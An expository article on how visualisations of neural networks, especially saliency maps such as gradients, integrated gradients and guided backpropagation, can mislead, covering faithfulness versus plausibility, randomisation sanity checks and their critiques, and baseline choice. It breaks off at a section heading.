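# Visualisation as model explanation: how pictures of part of a neural network can mislead

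## What a picture of part of a network can explain

Neural network visualisation means drawing some part of what a network contains or computes, so that people can form an idea of how it works. Some pictures colour the pixels of a photograph by how strongly they affected a classification. Others show an image built to activate one internal component as much as possible, the words from which a language model drew information, or a diagram of internal features with arrows between them. Engineers use such pictures to find faults, and doctors or auditors may use them to decide whether to trust an output.

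Researchers have visualised parts of neural networks for about as long as modern networks have worked well in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus drew what the parts of AlexNet, an early image classifier, responded to. The first layers responded to edges, and later layers to more complicated patterns. Others soon inspected text networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Twelve years later, Barez and colleagues write that researchers still do not understand how neural networks work. Each picture shows only a small part of a very large computation, so it can be correct about that part and still leave the viewer with a false belief about how the network reaches its output.

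### Layers, units and gradients

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightnesses of pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each label such as "dog" or "flute". Between the inputs and outputs are layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear step. The most common such step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The unit's output is called its activation. Training sets the weights by making many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Many image networks compute the same weighted sum at each position of the image,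 and researchers usually count the whole grid of results, called a channel, as one unit.

The gradient records how fast the output changes when each input value changes very slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.001 raises the "dog" score by 0.004, the gradient for that pixel is 4. An image with 10,000 pixel values has a gradient of 10,000 numbers. Displayed as colours in the shape of the image, these numbers make the simplest kind of saliency map, a picture that scores every part of an input for its importance to the output. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that one backward pass through the network yields the entire map, which helps explain why these maps became so popular. However, the gradient holds only for very small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a pixel went black.

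Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the steps in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. The model turns the token at each position into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers rather than replacing them. Attention layers move information between positions, and an attention weight is the share of one position's information that another position takes. MLP layers process the list at each position separately. The model then converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

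### Three things called an explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) puts the word "explanation" in quotation marks because people in the field use it for very different things. At least three of these uses need to be distinguished.

One is the full computation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives a small decision tree as a case where this works. A person can understand the whole tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions, so the tree explains every prediction it makes. Anyone with a large network's weights can print out its full computation too, but nobody could read it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a trade-off in which the complete description is the most faithful explanation available, but every step towards something a person can grasp removes detail.

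Another kind of explanation is a simpler model that imitates the network. A researcher can count how often the two models' predictions match, but a high match rate does not show how the network works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score used by US courts in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation could track the scores well by using race even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare imitations to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers but breaks down at very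 large and very small scales. Many imitations fit the network only near one input, which can mislead a user who does not know where the fit ends.

A partial view is a picture computed from some of a network's inputs, activations, weights or connections, with the rest left out. Unlike an imitating model, it predicts nothing by itself. Rudin gives the example of two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both mark a region that affected the score, but neither shows what the network did with that region, which is what would distinguish a husky from a flute. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly distinguishes imitating models from devices such as saliency maps, and argues that understanding a single decision requires some grasp of the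 model behind it.

These categories can overlap. Some diagrams of a language model's internal features show only part of an imitation of the model, so they can have both kinds of error.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards that earlier work had often treated as one, although an explanation can meet either without the other. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person.

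To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a text classifier with a heatmap, a coloured display of importance scores laid over the words. The heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions will improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. So neither better performance by users nor people finding the highlights convincing is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about someone like a judge, who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

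A heatmap can also be faithful to the network but look wrong to a reader. This is easiest to see when researchers have deliberately trained the network to rely on a meaningless cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. The experimenter plants a give-away word in the training texts, confirms that the trained classifier relies on it, and then checks whether an explanation method ranks that word near the top. A faithful heatmap has to highlight the planted word, even though no reader would regard it as evidence. The same difficulty can arise with photographs when nothing has been planted. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows a map for a cabbage butterfly that also highlights the leaf. Anyone who grades the map by how much of the colour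 falls on the butterfly will mark it down, although the leaf may well have contributed to the score. For text, Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well in tests on the model often miss the words that human annotators marked as evidence. The methods could be at fault, or the model could equally have used different words from those a person would use, and which is true cannot be determined from human annotations alone.

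Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the network, but there is no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers use indirect measures. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that an imitating model is usually judged by how closely its outputs match the network's, and a map of important inputs by what happens to the output when those inputs are disturbed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the second measure exact by requiring, among other conditions, that the scores predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input region or internal component, followed by a measurement of the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser criterion, that an observer who has the explanation should predict the model's behaviour on related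 inputs better than one who lacks it.

These tests can disagree, partly because they measure different things. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their internal steps also match. On Rudin's account, an imitation of COMPAS could match its outputs without matching its internal steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls assessing faithfulness an open problem, because results vary with the task and the model.

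Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the network differ. One counterexample therefore shows little. Knowing how large the errors are, and on which inputs they occur, is more useful.

### Four choices behind every partial view

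Whoever makes a partial view has to decide what goes into it, and the finished picture rarely carries a record of the decisions.

The maker of a map first picks an input, and often an output score to explain. A map for one photograph describes the network's behaviour on that photograph. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees the husky map without the flute map cannot tell that the two coincide.

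A picture also covers only one component, such as the pixels, one unit, or the attention weights of one layer. A picture of attention weights omits everything the MLP layers do. Sawant and Krejčí observe that even for the attention layers, it shows where information may have moved, but not what the information was or whether the output depended on it.

Most of the technical argument concerns the summary statistic, the rule that reduces many numbers to the few displayed. It might be a gradient, the change in output after a deletion, an average over many inputs or a maximum. For the methods they survey, Sarpong and Commey divide the choice of statistic into five choices, including what counts as the absence of an input, what the input is compared with, and which neighbouring inputs count as near. They hold that every method makes such assumptions. When two methods disagree about the same prediction,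 they think the most likely reason is that the methods compute different quantities, in which case disagreement is to be expected.

Displaying the results is the last step, and it can undo careful work done earlier. Chaszczewicz describes the standard gradient map as showing the magnitude of each gradient, so a pixel that raises the "dog" score looks the same as one that lowers it by the same amount. Normalisation, which rescales scores to fill the colour range, hides their absolute size, so scores of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same two colours as scores of 10 and 20. The equivalent step in diagrams is pruning, which deletes weak links to make the diagram legible. Suppose one link has a strength of 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each. A threshold of 0.05 leaves a single arrow, which accounts for 30% of the total strength.

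### One function, four correct results

A network with two inputs is enough to show how far correct pictures can diverge. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use one with a single internal unit, whose activation is h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The output is 1 − h, which comes to

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2).

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. One can think of x1 and x2 as two patches of a photograph, each enough by itself to show that there is a dog. At (1, 1), both patches are fully present and the inputs sum to 2, but the output is 1.

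Near (1, 1), the sum stays well above 1 under any small change, so the output does not change and the gradient is (0, 0). The gradient correctly shows that the output is not sensitive to tiny changes. Removing either input alone, by setting it to zero, leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. This correctly shows that neither input is necessary while the other is present. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two together account for all of it.

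The remaining calculation follows the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every point on it has the form (t, t), with t running from 0 to 1, and the sum of the inputs is 2t. Over the first half of the path the sum is below 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). Over the second half the output is flat and the gradient is (0, 0). The average along the path is (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying by the distance each input has travelled, which is 1, leaves it at (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues call this procedure integrated gradients. Its scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the starting point, here 1 − 0 = 1, a property known as completeness. The result says how to divide the total change between the inputs when both grow together from zero. (At t = 0.5 the function has a kink and no gradient. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients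 Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that kinks can leave such methods undefined, but a single point does not affect an average.)

All four results are correct, but as pictures they would leave very different impressions. Heatmaps of the gradient and of the single removals are both blank, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network ignores its inputs. A function that always outputs 1 would produce the same two blank maps, and only the double removal or the path method distinguishes it from f. Removing either patch alone leaves the output of f unchanged, but the path method colours both patches evenly, and a viewer would naturally infer that each contributed half and that removing one would halve the output. That inference is correct for a different function, (x1 + x2)/2, which gives the same map at (1, 1) and falls to 0.5 when one input is removed.

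*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable if running the model on some concrete input settles whether the claim is true. "Without x1 the output is still 1" is directly verifiable because anyone can run the network on (0, 1) and check the output. Running the network can't settle whether "x1 contributed half" is true, because that depends on a convention for sharing credit.

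The scores depend on the choice of baseline and method. The example so far has used zero as the baseline, the input that represents the absence of information. If the path starts at (0.5, 0.5) instead, a mid-grey in place of black, the output is already 1 at the start, so both scores fall to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise anyone choosing a reference to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Reputable methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

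With two inputs, a researcher can run all four combinations of present and absent and does not need a picture. Twenty patches give just over a million combinations, and the pixels of an ordinary photograph give far too many to run. Someone therefore has to choose a few quantities to compute for the picture, and a viewer who does not know which were chosen will tend to assume it was made to answer the question they already had in mind.

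In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find that interpretability studies often measure one quantity and draw conclusions about another. They use the statistical term "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer the question of interest. Suppose activations in one layer predict that a language model will refuse a request. A researcher may then say that the refusal can be read off from that layer. To say that the layer influences refusals, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the refusals change, and even that supports the claim only for the conditions tested. Any picture of part of a network needs the same care about what it shows, what viewers take it to show, and what test separates the two.

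## Saliency maps that look the same on an untrained network

A saliency map is meant to explain what a particular trained network does with an input. Training changes only the weights, so replacing them with random numbers removes everything the network has learned, and a map that depends on that learning should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested then-popular methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some produced almost the same map for the trained network and the random one.

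### Seven ways to score a pixel

In the formulas below, x is the input image and S(x) is the network's score for one label. The plain gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Researchers complained that these maps tend to look like speckle and that they go blank wherever the output has levelled off, as min(1, x1 + x2) did at (1, 1) in the earlier example. This second problem is called saturation.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, x · ∂S/∂x. For a linear function w1x1 + w2x2 it returns w1x1 and w2x2, the two terms that make up the output. The method was meant to give tidier maps and to help with saturation, although wherever the gradient is exactly zero, the product is zero too. Integrated gradients, the path method described earlier, deals with saturation more directly. With x′ as the baseline input, its scores are

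(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα.

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle. It makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise gᵢ to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps: (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ).

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards from the output to the pixels, and at each unit it computes a number R, the rate at which the output rises with that unit's activation. At a ReLU, it passes back R if the unit was active and zero if it was not. Guided backpropagation also passes back zero when R is negative. The resulting maps are much crisper, but they are no longer gradients. For example, the small network from the previous section has output 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (0.2, 0.2) the gradient is (1, 1), since raising either input raises the output. But the output falls as h rises,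 so R at the ReLU is −1. Guided backpropagation replaces it with zero, and the map is blank.

Grad-CAM was designed to show which region supports a chosen label. It works at the last convolutional layer, where each channel k is a coarse grid of activations Aᵏ. Averaging the gradient of S over that grid gives the channel a weight αₖ, and the map is

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result is a blurry patch of colour. Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the patch, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

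### Randomising Inception v3

Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. Its top five labels included the right one for 93.9% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They replaced its weights with random values in 17 steps, starting with the block nearest the output and continuing until every weight was random, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained. They ran the same tests on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

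The comparison used rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of pixels by importance. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. One version used the signed scores and another used their absolute values. The comparison also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and a measure based on the direction of edges.

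The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, changed as more layers were randomised, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same throughout. When only one layer was randomised, the first two maps again changed and the two guided maps barely did, whichever layer it was. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights. A radiologist shown only the trained network's map could easily take the neatly outlined bones as a sign that the network had learned to examine them.

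The results for the two Grad-CAM methods are less clear than the usual summary suggests. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM maps were among those that changed least as measured by SSIM, close to the guided methods, so the claim that Grad-CAM passed the test rests on the other comparisons. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, and it is odd for the product to stay the same when the Grad-CAM map changes. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) raised a related doubt. The product had to be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map was zero, but the figure showed colour there, and the reviewer thought the Guided Grad-CAM maps were just copies of the guided backpropagation ones. The finding for guided backpropagation doesn't depend on this, and other groups have since reproduced it.

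In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training set. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person looking at one would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A NIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by this test, because the features that help a network memorise an image could be the same ones that help classify it. If so, some similarity between the maps would be correct. This objection does not apply to the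 test with random weights.

### Why the bird stayed visible in integrated gradients

A viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both results follow from the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies (x − x′) by an averaged gradient. Only the averaged gradient depends on the network, and (x − x′) is the image itself when the baseline is black. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and the trained network's averaged gradients are 3, 2 and 2. The scores are 0, 0.2 and 1.8. A random network might have averaged gradients of −2, 3 and −3, which give scores of 0, 0.3 and −2.7. The pixels keep the same order by absolute value,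 but the brightest pixel falls from first to last when the signs are kept. Over thousands of pixels, such reversals happen about half the time, so the signed correlation is near zero.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already made much of this argument in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (2018). They were answering an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which made the broader claim that explanations from random and trained networks are similar both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly traced the result for digits to two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and counting the background. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero whatever the weights are.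 Shared zeros inflate rank correlation. For example, two vectors of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 once they have zeros in the same half of their positions. With the black pixels left out, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps dropped to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly got almost the same correlation (0.424) by multiplying the same images by two unrelated random vectors, so the remaining similarity came from the image, not the weights.

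They also blamed the display, which dropped the signs and rescaled every map to the full brightness range. The rescaling hid that a random network's scores add up to nearly zero. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of an "8" changed sign as the weights became random. They said that none of this makes the method trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the picture and not at the numbers. So the signed scores of integrated gradients do depend on what the network learned, but the usual picture of them can hide this.

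Adebayo and colleagues kept this distinction in their final paper. They counted the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, they reported that visual inspection and numerical comparison gave different results.

### Edge detection and recovery of the input

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that it looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. Most people would also expect an explanation of "bird" to show the bird's outline, so they would take an edge map for a good explanation.

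A very small convolutional network suggests where the edges come from. Suppose it slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine positions around it have an active ReLU. Within an even patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At the border of a wing, some are active and some are not, so the gradient stands out. This happens even if the filter is untrained. One NIPS reviewer objected that such a network is an edge detector with some pooling, so a map full of edges might explain it accurately. That seems right for this small network, so a likeness to edges is not by itself evidence that a map is bad; the randomisation result is much stronger evidence.

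In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that for a convolutional network with one hidden layer and enough random filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever label the map is computed for. The plain gradient of the same network is approximately random noise.

A two-dimensional example shows why. An arrow pointing right represents a patch of the image, and each filter is an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The ReLU switches off every filter that points away from the patch. In this example, the four active filters point 60° and 20° above the patch's direction and 20° and 60° below it, and their weights in the output are +1, −1, +1 and −1 respectively. The gradient is the sum of these arrows multiplied by their weights. The horizontal parts cancel, so the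 gradient points straight up, at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two arrows with negative weights and adds the other two, which gives an arrow only 20° from the patch. With many more filters, the vertical parts nearly cancel too, and the sum points almost exactly along the patch, so doing this for every patch rebuilds the image.

This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat. A random network in which every hidden unit was connected to every pixel produced noise, and even 70,000 hidden units on a smaller image gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

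Trained networks need a separate argument because their weights are not random. The claim is that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image, because the trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation rebuilds the rest. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a classifier from 2014. With the convolutional layers trained and the final layers random, the maps looked almost the same as those of the fully trained network. They then computed maps for two randomly chosen labels on each of 10,000 images. The two plain gradient maps differed far more than the two guided backpropagation maps did. Finally, they made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to label it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. A guided backpropagation map of a trained network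 can therefore reflect what the convolutional layers let through, but it has little to do with the choice between labels.

Related methods have a similar problem, though not always for the same reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. Some versions keep only the positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying a long chain of matrices with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that such a chain converges to a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting point into the same pattern, so in the limit the label affects only how bright the map is.

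*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extended the recovery proof to several of these methods, including LRP, and to a wider class of random weights. In their account, all of these methods discard negative terms as they work back from the output, which pulls the result towards the input. They are more positive about the maps than Nie and colleagues, and propose reading them as the input information that the network uses, instead of as scores for the pixels. This is a weaker reading than most users assume, since information can pass through the network without determining the predicted label.

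### Photographs with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle of the test but do not accept its conclusion about guided backpropagation, because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the trained network's map should outline that digit. If a random network's map outlines it too, the two maps look alike even though the trained network's map shows the right thing. Many ImageNet photographs have one centred object and could mislead in the same way. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and what the test images look like.

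They therefore built tasks where the right map and the random map should differ. In one, images contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. Another task joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's maps highlighted both. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude from this evidence that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

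The examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights, but they conflict less with Nie's account than they seem to. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn filters that block them, and a partial recovery of the image would then leave the baboon out. That recovery could still be no help in distinguishing an espresso from a banana. The 10,000-image experiment measured this sort of difference, but the two-object tasks did not.

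The result of the randomisation test can depend on the network, even for the same method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed version of guided backpropagation to networks that draw boxes around objects, to find what determined the position of each side of the box. The maps for one detector, Faster R-CNN, failed the test, while those for the other detectors did better.

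### Noise, and layers that survive the randomisation

Other critics object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with an occlusion test. They blurred the patches with the highest values in a map and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on the occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the randomisation ranking.

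Part of the explanation lies in SSIM. For two patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks do look rather like noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

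The order of randomisation also matters, because working down from the output leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. If a patch of grass doesn't affect the output of those layers, it can't affect the layers above, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Large activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and every large one is at least ten times the size of any small one. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that when the large activations' total contribution is positive, the small activations' total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left its output scores strongly correlated with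 the original ones, so a faithful map would not be expected to change much.

These are good reasons not to conclude much from a partly randomised network. They are weaker at the end of Adebayo's procedure, where every weight was random and guided backpropagation still produced an image of the bird. The occlusion result doesn't show that guided backpropagation explains the network's decision. Blurring the most detailed parts of an object will usually lower the score for its label, and a method that rebuilds those parts from the image would find them without using any information about the decision. Binder and colleagues themselves note that occlusion produces unnatural images and that its results depend on how one alters the patches.

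Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much the noise matters. They averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing, and randomised the network from the input upwards. Averaging made the gradient maps of the trained and random networks much more alike but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore favoured the gradient methods, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but averaging it out reduced the gap by only about a tenth.

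Hedström and colleagues also proposed measuring how much more disordered a map becomes when all the network's weights are randomised, instead of measuring how similar the maps are. By this measure, none of ten methods was consistently best across four pairings of network and dataset. The measure also has a flaw, because a map that changed completely but stayed equally orderly would score zero.

### The same test on text

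Traces of the input that persist after randomisation are much less of a problem for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients for Inception and for BERT, a 2018 transformer that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. On images, leaving out the factor (x − x′) almost halved the similarity between the results before and after randomisation. On text, that similarity was close to zero with or without the factor.

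Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that a text model turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers, none of which means anything to a reader. To get one score per word, software adds up the scores for the whole list, and positive and negative ones largely cancel. Multiplying by the input therefore leaves no visible trace like the outline of a bird in an image. But some of the contrast may come from the measures. They scored text with cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, and images with SSIM. When they used signed rank correlation on the images, the score also fell to about zero after the first layer. They advise drawing the map with and without the input factor to see how much of the picture disappears.

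### Reading a pass and a failure

A map that stays the same when every weight is random cannot be evidence of what the network learned, at least on that kind of image. An engineer looking for a fault that training introduced would see the same map whether or not the fault was there. The map may still reflect the image or the network's architecture, which doesn't change when the weights are randomised. The result can change with the task, as it did for Yona and Greenfeld, so a failure on single-object photographs is a reason to distrust the method on such photographs and to test it again on other tasks.

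Passing the test means much less than failing it, because random dots pass too. A pass rules out one kind of failure but doesn't show that the marked pixels affected the output as a viewer supposes. Designers can also aim for a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of gradient times input and LRP that remove much of the leftover bird as the weights become random. This makes the maps less misleading in one respect, but interventions are needed to test whether the remaining pixels are the right ones. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Researchers have since used random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for readable features inside a network.

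Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like the tokens of a text, have since replaced them in many uses. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran the randomisation test on a transformer they had modified so that patches exchange very little information and the final score is a sum of contributions from separate patches. Those contributions are its saliency map. After randomisation, the correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 and levelled off, and the example maps looked very different. The map passed the test, but it is built into an unusual network that is less accurate as a result, scoring 75.0% on ImageNet against 83.6% for a standard transformer of similar size. The result doesn't show how the gradient methods behave on standard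 vision transformers. Guided backpropagation would need a new definition there, because its rule applies to ReLUs and those networks normally use a smoother function.

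## What a saliency map leaves undetermined

Integrated gradients depends on what a network has learned, at least when the display keeps the signs of the scores, but its map can still leave the viewer's question unanswered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a photograph has thousands of pixels to score and only one prediction to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit that prediction. Every method needs further assumptions to pick one set.

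### Black pixels and black baselines

An integrated gradients map depends on the choice of baseline input. The formula multiplies an average gradient by the difference between pixel and baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, however strongly the network depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) includes such a map for a photograph of a killer whale, made with the image classifier Inception V4, in which the black parts of the animal are not highlighted. A viewer could easily conclude, without good evidence, that the network recognised the whale by its white patches. Those patches would have scored zero if the baseline had been white.

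Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk. The inventors of integrated gradients acknowledged this behaviour, which is consistent with using the baseline to stand for missing information. But in a picture of a killer whale, a black baseline treats the animal's black markings as missing information, when they are part of what it looks like.

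Several other baselines avoid the problem but have drawbacks. Giving every pixel the permitted value furthest from its own ensures that no difference is zero, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the photograph. A blurred copy contains less, but it gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours, because blurring changes those most. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which leaves gaps in the map unless one averages over many noisy baselines. One can also average over training photographs, so that the scores compare this image with typical ones.

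Sturmfels and colleagues compared these options on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the network's score for the right label fell. Baselines made from training photographs or uniform noise did better than most of the others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. Whoever runs the test must also decide what a missing pixel looks like, and that choice can favour one of the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues did not declare any baseline the best.

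In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods for ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, and also found that the ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that the best method can depend on the replacement even for a linear model. For example, if the model is 3x1 + x2 and the input is (0.1, 1), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1. By this test x2 matters more, which agrees with gradient times input. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when it is added to x1 as when it is added to x2, so by that test x1 matters more, which agrees with the plain gradient.

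None of the existing replacements Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image reasonably natural. They propose computing a replacement image for each network, designed to leave the units just before the output inactive, and report that it gives a better compromise between the two.

### A shift that the network cancels

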